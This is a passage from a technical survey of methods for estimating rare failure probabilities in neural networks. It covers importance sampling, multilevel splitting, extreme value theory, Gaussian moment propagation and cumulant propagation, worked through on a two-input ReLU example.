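Importance sampling centred on (2, 2) has the same problem. Its estimate is still correct on average, but only about 8 samples in a billion land in the second region, and a sample at the edge of that region would have a weight of about 163,000. Any run of practical size will therefore give an estimate near 0.0023 with a small reported error. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), which studies the testing of self-driving cars, warns that such underestimates are extremely hard to detect. The paper's method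 used a neural network to build the proposal and needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

One remedy is to find every important failure point and build a proposal that covers them all. In *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, Bai, Huang and colleagues find the points with mixed-integer programming, an exact search over the on-off patterns of the units. Their method has efficiency guarantees, but the search can take exponentially long on a large network. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) instead trains several flexible proposals and pushes them apart so that they cover different parts of the failure region. Such training can still miss a region that no sample has reached, but defensive sampling helps here as well. If 10% of draws came from the original input distribution, about one draw in 4,300 overall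 would land in the second region of the example, so a run of 20,000 would very probably reveal it.

Wang, Katsevich and Tong improve the proposal around a single design point by drawing the distance past the boundary from an exponential distribution, which resembles the true distribution of failures more closely than a shifted Gaussian does. A second component on the near side of the boundary covers failures that the approximate boundary leaves out. They prove that the relative error stays bounded as the event becomes rarer and grows only moderately with the number of inputs. The proof assumes that one design point dominates and that the boundary is smooth near it. Their experiments include a diffusion problem but no image classifiers.

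Adversarial attacks already search for nearby inputs that make a neural network fail. In *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling*, Tit and Furon (2024) use these attacks to place the proposal distribution. They obtained accurate estimates on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The method depends on the attack finding the right region, and they report that it cannot handle images as large as those in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

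### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids having to guess a proposal. It uses a score $s(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to failure, with failure at $s(x)\ge0$, and writes the small probability as a product of larger ones:

$$P(s\ge0)=P(s\ge L_1)\,P(s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1)\cdots P(s\ge0\mid s\ge L_{K-1}).$$

Webb and colleagues brought the adaptive version to neural networks in 2018. It works as follows:

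1. Draw $N$ inputs from the input distribution and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level so that a fixed share of the inputs, usually a tenth, reaches it. If that level is above zero, use zero.
3. Record the share that reached the level, and discard the rest.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ inputs again.
5. Move each copy many times by small random steps. Accept or reject each step by a rule that preserves the input distribution, and reject every step that falls below the level.
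6. Return to step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded shares.

In the two-input example, the score is the output minus 4. The first level is an output of 1.97, which a tenth of the inputs exceed. The second is 3.31, which a tenth of those inputs exceed. Of the inputs that exceed 3.31, 23.7% also exceed 4, so the probability of an output above 4 is $0.1\times0.1\times0.237=0.00237$.

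The saving is small here but grows quickly as the event gets rarer. If the moves make the copies nearly independent, the squared relative errors of the levels add, and each level with a share of one tenth contributes $9/N$. A probability of one in a billion has nine such levels, so a 10% relative error requires about 8,100 inputs per level. With 1,000 moves for each copy, the total is about 65 million network evaluations, compared with 100 billion for plain sampling.

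Engineers call this method subset simulation, as *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) notes. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) warns that too few samples at each level can make the final estimate very inaccurate. Copies of a few surviving samples also tend to stay near the originals, so the sample can lose a failure region at an early level.

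Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether they will collide. Formal verification had already shown that the network violates 172 of the benchmark's 500 properties. Using 10,000 inputs per level and 1,000 moves per input, splitting found violations of all 172, while 10 billion plain samples found none for the eight rarest. By the zero-failure rule, each of those eight probabilities is very likely below 3 in 10 billion. A typical splitting run took three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

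They then estimated how often random noise changes the answer of image classifiers, the largest of which had 2 million parameters. Splitting agreed with plain sampling wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. On the largest network, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes, while plain sampling took an hour. Estimates for rarer failures could not be checked independently. If a network never fails, the levels would keep rising forever, so the algorithm stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a chosen probability. A zero therefore means that the search found no failure, but failures may still exist.

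The score must also distinguish samples that are closer to the extreme event from those farther away. If we lower the mean of both inputs in the two-input example to −2, the output is exactly zero for 95.5% of inputs. The cutoff for the top tenth is then also zero, and every input reaches it, so the algorithm keeps all the samples, multiplies the estimate by one and never advances. A better score would use the sums before the ReLU, which still vary when the output does not. A yes-or-no failure signal is even worse because it gives no intermediate levels. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) reports that adaptive importance sampling also works poorly with such signals.

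### Using gradients and learned scores

Random steps become inefficient when there are many inputs, because few directions lead towards failure. The gradient of the network points in a useful direction and costs about as much as two ordinary evaluations. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023) built a splitting method on this in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*. Their method replaces the hard levels with a smooth family of distributions,

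$$\pi_\lambda(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{-\lambda\max(-s(x),\,0)}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ this is the input distribution. As $\lambda$ grows, inputs that fall short of failure become less probable, until only failures remain. Because the distributions are smooth, each move can follow the gradient and still satisfy the acceptance rule.

On a linear model with a known failure probability of $10^{-12}$, the gradient-based versions were clearly more accurate than random steps for the same number of network evaluations. At $10^{-6}$ the advantage was smaller, and it disappeared for large budgets. On an MNIST classifier, the method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500 moves per input to reach an average estimate that the gradient-based method reached with ten, and its estimates were too low with fewer moves. The reference values for MNIST came from a long run of the gradient-based method, but the other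 methods converged to the same values when they had enough moves. Tit, Furon and Rousset also tested ResNet18, a network with 11 million parameters that classifies ImageNet photographs. There the Webb method returned zero even with its largest settings, although the gradient-based method found failures, so an estimate of zero can result from slow movement even when failures exist.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* uses similar gradient-guided sampling to improve a classifier instead of measuring it. The samples concentrate on damaging disturbances, and training then gives less weight to the most extreme ones.

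Another approach is to learn the score. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) pass each input through a network that separates failures from normal cases, then score it by how close it lies to the known failures. They tested this on 100 MNIST images with random disturbances. A million plain samples per image gave a reference failure probability that averaged 0.40%. Five versions of the learned score also gave 0.40%, using about 660,000 to 715,000 evaluations, while a standard version of subset simulation gave 0.96% using 447,000. They attribute that error to a badly placed threshold, which made the standard version count too many inputs as failures.

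Plain sampling can easily estimate a probability of 0.4%, so the experiment tests accuracy more than the ability to estimate much rarer events. The learned score also requires labelled examples of failure, which may not exist for the rarest events. *SCARCE* adds a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true probability, even if the user stops the calculation early. This assumes that each level's estimate is not too high on average. The guarantee limits false alarms, but it does not limit underestimates, which are the dangerous error for safety.

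The earlier paper *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses splitting to test whether the failure probability is below a critical level, with theoretical guarantees for a finite number of samples. Such a test suits a safety requirement better than an estimate alone.

### Extrapolating beyond the largest sample

Extreme value theory uses the shape of the tail within the samples to predict the tail beyond them. Under weak conditions, the outputs above a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

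$$P(Y>y\mid Y>u)\approx\Big(1+\gamma\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\Big)_+^{-1/\gamma},$$

where the subscript + replaces negative values with zero. The scale $\sigma$ sets how quickly the tail falls, and the shape $\gamma$ sets its type. A positive $\gamma$ gives a heavy tail, a negative one gives a tail that ends at a finite maximum, and $\gamma=0$ gives an exponential decline. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) review the theory in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*. The choice of threshold involves a compromise: a high one leaves few samples for the fit, and a low one includes outputs that do not follow the formula yet.

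The two-input example has a tail of the exponential type. With the threshold at 3.31, the output exceeds it 1% of the time, by 0.47 on average. The formula gives a probability of $0.01\times e^{-0.69/0.47}\approx0.0023$ that the output exceeds 4, only 3% below the true value. For an output above 8, it gives about 5 in 10 million, which is almost 60 times the true probability of about 8 in a billion. The error arises even though the threshold and the average excess are exact, because a Gaussian tail falls faster than an exponential one. The approximation becomes accurate as the threshold rises, but a finite sample limits how high the threshold can go.

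In *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, Junike and Oesting (2025) tested the theory on a real network to estimate how often it makes large pricing errors. The network has three hidden layers of 300 units and prices stock options from five inputs. The error must have a maximum because the inputs are bounded and the error is continuous, so they designed an estimator that always gives a negative $\gamma$. Fitting the tail to the 270 largest errors among 100,000 samples gave accurate probabilities from 0.25% down to 0.01%. Below that, the estimates became unreliable because the maximum is hard to estimate. A probability of 0.01% still corresponds to about ten of the 100,000 samples, so the method was not reliable for errors too rare to appear in the data, where extrapolation would have been most useful.

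Fitting one curve to all the samples can be worse, because most of them carry little information about the tail. In the slope study, a lognormal curve fitted to the 1,000 plain samples gave a failure probability 2.7 times higher than importance sampling did.

Engelke and colleagues stress that data contain no information about regions without samples, so any guarantee there needs an extra assumption. Extreme value theory assumes that the tail continues smoothly in the form it has near the threshold. A neural network can break that assumption. Suppose its output jumps to 100 in a small region that contains one in a million inputs. There is about a 90% chance that 100,000 samples all miss the region, and the fitted tail is then the same as if the region did not exist.

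## How are means and variances carried from layer to layer, and why can the tail come out wrong?

Layer-by-layer methods describe the numbers inside a network by a mean and a covariance matrix, and update both at each layer as if the distribution were Gaussian, without random sampling. The mean and variance are often within one or two percent of the true values, but the true distribution can differ greatly from the Gaussian far from the mean. A failure probability calculated from the Gaussian can therefore be wrong by a factor of 45, as in the two-input example, or by much more.

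### The linear part of a layer

Suppose the numbers entering a layer have mean vector $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. The diagonal of $S$ holds the variance of each number, and the other entries hold the covariances between pairs. The weighted sums $Wx+b$ then have

$$\text{mean}=Wm+b,\qquad \text{covariance}=W S W^{\top}.$$

Both rules are exact for any distribution with a mean and a variance. The activation function is harder, and there are two main ways to handle it.

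### Linearisation

Linearisation replaces the activation function $\phi$ with its tangent at the mean:

$$m\mapsto\phi(m),\qquad S\mapsto D S D,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the slopes $\phi'(m_i)$. For ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit's mean input is positive and 0 if it is negative. Chaining the layers together gives an output with mean $f(m)$ and covariance $J S J^{\top}$, where the Jacobian $J$ holds the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its inputs. Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, use this shortcut to avoid storing a covariance matrix for every layer. Computing $J$ costs about as many network evaluations as there are inputs or outputs, whichever is fewer.

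They also prove that linearisation gives the best Gaussian approximation, in total variation distance, to the output of a single ReLU unit with a normally distributed input, if we count a single point as a Gaussian with zero variance. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. When the mean input is positive, the linearised Gaussian has the correct density for every positive output. Its only error is to spread the probability that belongs at zero, which is less than one half, over negative numbers. When the mean input is negative, more than half of the probability lies at exactly zero. The only Gaussian that puts any probability there is a point mass at zero, which is what linearisation gives.

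This result does not guarantee accurate tail probabilities. A unit whose input has mean −1 and standard deviation 1 gives a positive output 16% of the time, but its linearised output is always zero. Total variation measures absolute error, so missing a rare event entirely adds very little to it.

Linearisation also works for Cauchy inputs, which have no mean or variance for other methods to match. A Cauchy distribution has a centre and a scale $\gamma$ instead. A weighted sum of independent Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, so the linearised output is Cauchy with scale $\sum_j|J_j|\gamma_j$. If the inputs of the two-input example were standard Cauchy and we used slope 1 for both units, the linearised network would exceed 4 with probability 0.15, compared with a true value of 0.17. The estimate is slightly low because a large negative input can cancel a large positive one in the linear version,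 which ReLU prevents.

### Moment matching

Moment matching leaves the activation function as it is and calculates the mean and variance of its output. If $y$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$E[\mathrm{ReLU}(y)]=\mu\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac\mu\sigma\Big)+\sigma\,g\!\Big(\frac\mu\sigma\Big),$$

$$E[\mathrm{ReLU}(y)^2]=(\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac\mu\sigma\Big)+\mu\sigma\,g\!\Big(\frac\mu\sigma\Big),$$

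where $g$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its CDF. The variance is the second quantity minus the square of the first. Thompson and McCrory (2026), in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons*, credit both formulas to a 1999 paper by Frey and Hinton on Gaussian belief networks.

The formulas require a Gaussian input, so before each activation after the first, moment matching replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian that has the calculated mean and covariance. Some such replacement is needed because of Macdonald and Wäldchen's theorem. A network with Gaussian inputs and a single hidden layer needs no replacement before its activation, so the output's mean and variance are exact.

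The covariance between two ReLU outputs took much longer to solve. Gast and Roth (2018), in *Lightweight Probabilistic Deep Networks*, built on Frey and Hinton's work but carried only a mean and a variance for each unit. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, found a series for the covariance between the outputs $z_i$ and $z_j$ of two units whose inputs have correlation $\rho$:

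$$\mathrm{Cov}(z_i,z_j)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\rho^k}{k!}\Big(\sigma_i^k\frac{\partial^k E[z_i]}{\partial\mu_i^k}\Big)\Big(\sigma_j^k\frac{\partial^k E[z_j]}{\partial\mu_j^k}\Big).$$

For ReLU, the first term is $\rho\sigma_i\sigma_j\,\Phi(\mu_i/\sigma_i)\,\Phi(\mu_j/\sigma_j)$, which is the covariance before the activation multiplied by each unit's probability of being on. Wright and colleagues tested the series on units with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The largest error was 0.020 with one term and 0.0004 with four, compared with 0.116 for an earlier approximation.

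Two papers then replaced the infinite series with closed formulas that use the CDF of a pair of correlated normal variables. Thompson and McCrory did this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. They tested their formulas on networks that estimate the condition of lithium-ion batteries, and the difference from Monte Carlo estimates shrank with more samples at the rate expected from sampling error alone. *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks* (Kuang and Lin, 2026) also covers GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU), sine activations and residual layers, which add a layer's input to its output. Its formulas do not cover softmax, which language models use to turn attention scores into weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) treats covariance propagation as a special case of a method that can also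 track third and higher cumulants.

### Keeping or dropping the covariances

In a layer with $n$ units, running the network once takes about $n^2$ multiplications, while calculating $WSW^{\top}$ takes about $n^3$. Carrying the full covariance matrix therefore takes roughly as much computation as running $n$ random samples. For their largest MNIST experiments, Petersen and colleagues put the computation needed for an existing approximation to full moment matching at more than 12,500 ordinary network evaluations per input. Their Jacobian shortcut needs less computation but is still slow on larger networks. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training images with ResNet-18 took 10 seconds normally, 29 seconds with variances only, and 251 seconds with covariances.

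Dropping the covariances treats the units of a layer as independent, which can make the variance too large or too small. For example, if two ReLU units share a single standard normal input $x$, treating them as independent gives their sum a variance of 0.68. The true variance is 0.36 if the units compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, because one is off whenever the other is on, and 1.36 if both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

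Kuang and Lin give an example in which the error grows with the width of the layer. A network copies one standard normal input into $m$ hidden units and averages them, so the output equals the input and has variance 1. Treating the copies as independent gives a variance of $1/m$. With 100 copies, the estimated standard deviation is 0.1, so an output above 2 appears to be more than 20 standard deviations from the mean, although it occurs 2.3% of the time.

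Petersen and colleagues observed a similar effect in trained networks. They sent Gaussian noise through ten iris-flower classifiers, each with four ReLU layers, and compared each estimate with a million samples. At a noise level of 0.1, the linearised distribution overlapped with the true one by 98% when they kept the covariances and by 24% when they dropped them. For moment matching, the figures were 97% and 26%. Without covariances, both methods greatly underestimated the spread of the outputs.

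Leaving out covariances reduced accuracy less for ResNet-18, where the comparison covered only how often the network chose each class. With noise of 0.1 on every pixel, the total variation error of linearisation was 0.037 with covariances and 0.049 without. The chosen class depends only on which score is highest, and noise often doesn't change that, so errors in the spread of the scores matter less.

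### The two-input example

In the two-input example, each unit receives a standard normal input, so $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$. The moment-matching formulas give each unit's output a mean of 0.399 and a variance of 0.341. The units are independent, so their sum has mean 0.80 and variance 0.68, and both values are exact. The failure threshold of 4 is 3.88 standard deviations above the mean. A Gaussian exceeds that level with probability 0.00005, but the true probability is 0.00237, about 45 times as high.

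| | Exact | Moment matching | Linearisation, slope 1 | Linearisation, slope 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Variance | 0.68 | 0.68 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability of an output above 2 | 9.5% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 0 |
| Above 3 | 1.8% | 0.38% | 1.7% | 0 |
| Above 4 | 0.24% | 0.0053% | 0.23% | 0 |
| Above 5 | 0.020% | 0.000018% | 0.020% | 0 |

Moment matching fails here because ReLU changes the two sides of the distribution differently. Without ReLU, the output would be $x_1+x_2$, which has variance 2. ReLU reduces the variance to 0.68 by setting negative inputs to zero, but it leaves large positive inputs unchanged. The upper tail therefore still falls about as slowly as that of a Gaussian with variance 2, while the matched Gaussian, with variance 0.68, falls much faster. The matched Gaussian underestimates the tail probability by a factor of 1.3 at an output of 2 and by a factor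 of more than 1,000 at 5.

Linearisation gives two very different answers because the mean input lies exactly at the kink of both ReLUs, where the slope is undefined. With slope 0, the linearised output is always zero, so the estimated probability of failure is zero. With slope 1, the output is $x_1+x_2$, which exceeds 4 with probability 0.0023. In the proof by Petersen and colleagues, the two slopes tie in total variation when the mean is exactly zero, and their formula uses slope 1. Moving both means slightly would break the tie, but the estimate would be about 0.0023 for means of 0.001 and zero for means of −0.001, even though the true probability would be almost the same in both cases.

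The estimate with slope 1 is only 1% too low, even though its mean and variance are badly wrong. It is close because both inputs are positive in most failures, and there the linear version equals the network. This accuracy depends on the signs of the weights. If the network computed $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ instead, linearisation with slope 1 would again give 0.0023, which would be more than 100 times too high. In the linear version a very negative $x_2$ raises the output, but in the real network that unit outputs zero. Moment matching would be too low by a factor of about 30.

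### Does a wider network make the Gaussian safe?

The usual argument for the Gaussian approximation is the central limit theorem, by which a sum of many nearly independent terms is close to Gaussian. Wright and colleagues cite it as a loose justification, because practical networks have high dimensions. In a wider version of the example, a network adds up 100 ReLU units, each with its own standard normal input. The Gaussian gives a probability of 0.00135 for an output more than three standard deviations above the mean, which is within a factor of two of the true value, about 0.0024. At six standard deviations, the Gaussian gives one in a billion, and the true value is about 50 times higher. Adding more units improves the approximation near the mean much sooner than in the far tail.

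Real networks may benefit less because their units share inputs. An ACAS Xu network has 50 units per layer but only five inputs, so the units cannot all vary independently.

### Accuracy near the centre and in the tail

Experiments that compare these methods with sampling mostly measure the centre of the distribution. Wright and colleagues tested moment matching on random networks and on a classifier trained on MNIST, using 75,000 samples for each comparison. On average, the estimated means were within 0.1% of the sampled ones and the variances within 2%. An older method, which approximates the network by a simpler piecewise-linear one, underestimated the variances of the MNIST classifier's scores by roughly 30% to 40%. The comparison covers only means and variances, although 75,000 samples would have been enough for a rough check of the tail, since a failure probability of 0.1% would have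 produced about 75 failures.

Kuang and Lin tested random networks with more than one hidden layer. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. When the input variance was large, the median error of linearisation was about 340 times that of moment matching. The unscented transformation, which runs the network on a few chosen inputs, had a median error 33 or 2,000 times that of moment matching, depending on the version. But they compared each estimate with a Gaussian that had the network's true mean and covariance. On the two-input example, moment matching would have zero error by this measure and still underestimate the failure probability by a factor of 45. *Uncertainty Propagation through Trained Deep Neural Networks Using Factor Graphs* (2023) also reduces the sampled outputs to a Gaussian before comparing them with its estimate.

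Petersen and colleagues compared their estimates with the full sampled distribution. With noise of 1 on the iris networks, the linearisation estimate overlapped with the sampled distribution by 87%. A Gaussian fitted to 1,000 samples, which should have nearly the right mean and covariance, overlapped by only 79%. So matching the mean and covariance does not always give the Gaussian that overlaps best. Even an overlap of 99.9% allows an error of 0.1 percentage points in the tail probability, which is almost half of the failure probability in the two-input example.

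Kuang and Lin also prove that, when the input noise is small, halving its standard deviation reduces the error of moment matching by a factor of about 16, compared with about 4 for linearisation. This result holds for any fixed number of layers, but it requires a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. It also bounds the error only for averages of smooth functions of the output. A tail probability is the average of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, so the result does not cover it.

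A tail error in one layer can become a large error in the next. Kuang and Lin construct a network whose hidden value is either 0 or 2 with equal probability. The next unit switches on only if that value exceeds 3, which never happens. Moment matching replaces the hidden value with a Gaussian of mean 1 and variance 1, which exceeds 3 with probability 2.3%. If the last weight is 1,000, the estimated output has a mean of about 23 and a standard deviation of about 150, but the true output is always zero. Moment matching predicts failures that cannot occur in this network, but it missed most of the real failures in the two-input example.

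### Networks that run in a loop

When a network runs in a loop, as in an autoregressive model, one forecast may repeat the Gaussian approximation hundreds of times. The approximation can still work well, as *Sampling-Free Probabilistic Deep State-Space Models* (2023) shows for a simulated system, where the mean and variance of a forecast several steps ahead closely match those from sampling.

Adams and Venturi tested a harder case, the Lorenz-63 system, whose three equations are a standard example of chaos. Small differences between starting points grow about a hundredfold over 5.1 units of time. Their network advances the system by 0.01 units per step, and both the starting point and the network's weights are uncertain. They linearised the network at each step and carried a single Gaussian forward. The Gaussian's variance was too large at first, then grew out of control after about 200 steps.

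The true trajectories move apart but stay within a limited region, because the system bends them back. A linear approximation around one trajectory includes the moving apart but not the bending back, so the estimated variance can grow without limit. Replacing the single Gaussian with a mixture of 10 to 20 Gaussians did not help much.

Adams and Venturi fixed the instability by returning partly to sampling:

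1. Draw many starting points, called particles, from the input distribution.
2. Move each particle with the network's average weights, and use linearisation to track a small Gaussian around it.
3. Every 20 steps or so, draw a new position for each particle from its Gaussian and reset that Gaussian's variance to zero.

With 1,000 particles, the results closely matched the mean, covariance and overall shape of 3,000 Monte Carlo trajectories, and 100 particles performed comparably. Waiting too long between resets brought the instability back, while resetting too often made the spread too small. The comparison is a weak test of accuracy for rare events, since an event with probability 0.1% would occur only about three times in 3,000 trajectories.

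The small Gaussians represent only the uncertainty in the weights. If the weights are fixed and only the starting point is uncertain, the Gaussians have zero variance, and the method becomes ordinary Monte Carlo sampling.

Covariances matter here as well, because the same weights act at every step and the state of the system becomes correlated with them. For a second chaotic system with 200 variables and a network with about 300,000 weights and biases, storing these correlations for 100 particles took about 48 gigabytes. Leaving out these correlations made the estimated variance much too small.

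### When a Gaussian estimate is good enough

A Gaussian estimate is often good enough for an interval that should contain most outputs. In the two-input example, moment matching gives a 95% interval from −0.82 to 2.42, and 95.0% of the outputs fall inside it. But the remaining 5% all lie above the interval, where the Gaussian estimate puts only 2.5%. Petersen and colleagues tested 95% prediction intervals from linearisation on eight standard regression datasets. On average, between 91% and 95% of the test points fell inside, and the intervals were often at least as narrow as those of competing methods.

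These methods are also fast when the network has few outputs or narrow layers. For a network with one output, linearisation needs one evaluation and one gradient, whereas plain sampling needs tens of thousands of evaluations even for the two-input example. The calculation also gives the same result every time. Thompson and McCrory count this as an advantage over sampling because anyone can reproduce the result without a record of the random draws.

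The estimates can also guide training. If we count failures in a fixed set of samples, a tiny change in the weights usually leaves the count unchanged, so the count provides no gradient for training. For a threshold $t$, a Gaussian estimate with mean $m_y$ and standard deviation $s_y$ gives a failure probability of $\Phi\big((m_y-t)/s_y\big)$, which changes smoothly with the weights. Training can reduce this estimate by lowering the mean or the variance, but the rare failures may remain. If an output jumps to 100 for one in a million inputs, those inputs add only 0.0001 to the mean and about 0.01 to the variance, so removing them does little to lower the estimate.

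## Does tracking more than mean and variance capture the tail?

Tracking more than the mean and variance captures more of the tail, but how much more depends on the network. In the two-input example, adding a measure of asymmetry raises the estimated failure probability from about 0.00005 to about 0.0006, still below the true value of 0.0024. On wide, shallow networks with random weights, the same idea gives usable estimates of probabilities 100 times smaller than plain sampling could measure with the same amount of computation. The accuracy falls as networks get deeper, and the guarantees do not cover trained networks.

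### Cumulants

The mean and variance are the first two cumulants of a distribution. The third cumulant measures how lopsided the distribution is, and the fourth measures how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian's. A Gaussian's cumulants are all zero from the third onwards, so these higher cumulants describe how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. A group of variables also has joint cumulants, written $\kappa[X_i,X_j,\dots]$, and the joint cumulant of two variables is their covariance.

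The partition formula defines all of them through averages of products:

$$E[X_1X_2\cdots X_k]=\sum_{\pi}\prod_{B\in\pi}\kappa_B.$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all partitions, which are the ways of dividing the $k$ variables into groups, and $\kappa_B$ is the joint cumulant of the variables in group $B$. Each group contributes its cumulant, and the formula multiplies these within a partition and adds up over all partitions. Three copies of a single variable $Y$ have five partitions: one group of three, three ways to split off a single copy, and one with every copy alone. Therefore

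$$E[Y^3]=\kappa_3+3\kappa_2\kappa_1+\kappa_1^3.$$

For one ReLU unit in the two-input example, the average cube is 0.7979, the mean is 0.3989 and the variance is 0.3408. The third cumulant is therefore 0.7979 − 0.4079 − 0.0635 = 0.3265. Cumulants of independent variables add, so the network's output has a third cumulant of twice that, 0.653. The output's standard deviation is 0.826, and dividing the third cumulant by the cube of this gives a skewness of 1.16, compared with zero for a symmetric distribution.

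### From cumulants to a tail probability

The failure probability is the average of a function that equals 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. A Hermite expansion rewrites such a function as a sum of polynomials, beginning with

$$He_1(z)=z,\qquad He_2(z)=z^2-1,\qquad He_3(z)=z^3-3z.$$

These polynomials are uncorrelated under a standard Gaussian, so we can calculate each coefficient separately. If we stop after a few terms, we get the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error.

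To get the failure probability, we average the expansion over the true output distribution. Let $z=(t-m)/\sigma$ be the threshold measured in standard deviations above the mean. The terms in $He_1$ and $He_2$ average to zero because the Gaussian already has the right mean and variance. The average of $He_3$ is the skewness $\gamma_3$, which gives

$$P(Y>t)\approx 1-\Phi(z)+\frac{\gamma_3}{6}(z^2-1)\,g(z),$$

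where $g$ is again the standard normal density. In the two-input example $z=3.88$, so $z^2-1=14.0$ and $g(z)=0.000216$. The Gaussian part is 0.00005 and the correction is $0.193\times14.0\times0.000216\approx0.00059$. Their sum, 0.00064, is 12 times the Gaussian estimate but still less than a third of the true probability.

Including the fourth cumulant adds two more terms, one of which contains the square of the skewness:

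$$\Big[\frac{\gamma_4}{24}(z^3-3z)+\frac{\gamma_3^2}{72}(z^5-10z^3+15z)\Big]g(z).$$

Here $\gamma_4$ is the fourth cumulant divided by $\sigma^4$, which is 1.20 in the example.

| Output above | Exact | Gaussian | With third cumulant | With third and fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 7.3% | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 0.38% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 0.24% | 0.0053% | 0.064% | 0.26% |
| 5 | 0.020% | 0.000018% | 0.00047% | 0.0049% |

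The last column's very close match at a threshold of 4 is partly luck. The estimate is too high at 3 and about a quarter of the true value at 5, so it must cross the true curve somewhere in between.

A corrected Gaussian is also no longer a proper probability distribution. With the third cumulant alone, the formula gives a probability of −1.3% for outputs below −1.1. We also can't count on adding more cumulants to fix the tail. Under Harald Cramér's classical condition, the series converges if the tail falls faster than that of a Gaussian with twice the matched variance. Twice the matched variance here is 1.36, but the actual tail falls like that of a Gaussian with variance 2, so the condition fails.

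Corrections of this kind stay accurate further into the tail when a sum has many terms, but only up to a point. With 100 independent ReLU units instead of two, the skewness drops to 0.16. At three standard deviations above the mean, the third-order estimate is 0.0023 and the true probability is about 0.0024. At six standard deviations, the estimate is about 7 in a billion, while the true value is near 50 in a billion.

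### Cumulant propagation

The calculation above was easy because the network has one hidden layer and independent units. Wu and colleagues, at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, developed an algorithm that carries cumulants through many layers. It takes the weights of one particular network and estimates the average of each output over standard normal inputs, without running the network on any of them. Their networks have $n$ units in every layer and no biases. The steps are:

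1. Choose the highest order $K$ of cumulants to track.
2. Start from the inputs, which have variance 1 and covariance 0. All their other cumulants are zero.
3. At each matrix multiplication, apply the weights once for every index of a cumulant. For the third order this means
$$\kappa[(Wx)_i,(Wx)_j,(Wx)_k]=\sum_{a,b,c}W_{ia}W_{jb}W_{kc}\,\kappa[x_a,x_b,x_c].$$
4. At each activation function, take the Hermite expansion for every unit, centred on a Gaussian with that unit's mean and variance. Combine its coefficients with the incoming cumulants to get the outgoing ones, and leave out terms that are negligible in a wide network.
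5. After the last layer, report the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated means.

Step 3 is exact, so all the error comes from step 4. For a standard normal input, the Hermite expansion of ReLU up to degree two is $0.399+0.5z+0.199(z^2-1)$. At $z=2$ this gives almost exactly 2, which is correct, but at $z=4$ it gives 5.4 instead of 4. The fit puts little weight on inputs that large because a Gaussian rarely produces them.

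With $K=2$ the algorithm is a form of covariance propagation. A simple version of step 4 keeps only the first term of the covariance series of Wright and colleagues, which causes a serious error in each unit's variance. Successive terms of the series contain higher powers of the covariance between two units. Two different units in a wide random network typically have a covariance of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.06 at width 256, so for standard normal units the second term adds only about 2% to the first. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. For a ReLU unit with a standard normal input, the first term alone gives a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.34, whatever the width.

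Wu and colleagues solve this with power cumulants. When the same unit would appear several times in a cumulant, they treat a power of its output as a single variable, for example $\kappa[X_1^2,X_2]$ in place of $\kappa[X_1,X_1,X_2]$. They expand the power of the activation function directly, then recover the ordinary cumulants through the partition formula. At $K=2$, this makes each unit's variance exact for a Gaussian input, so only the covariances between different units are approximate. When $K$ is odd, they also track one number from the next order up, which at $K=1$ is the sum of all the variances in a layer. Without these two adjustments, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider.

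Storing and multiplying large tables takes most of the memory and computation. A layer of 256 units has about 17 million third-order cumulants if we ignore symmetry. For $K\ge3$, the factorised version of the algorithm stores the highest-order table as a combination of smaller pieces, which take on the order of $n^{K-1}$ numbers instead of $n^K$. It gives the same answer and reduces the running time by a factor of about $n$. An augmented version also tracks part of the next order, which lowers the error but takes more computation.

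### What the theorems guarantee

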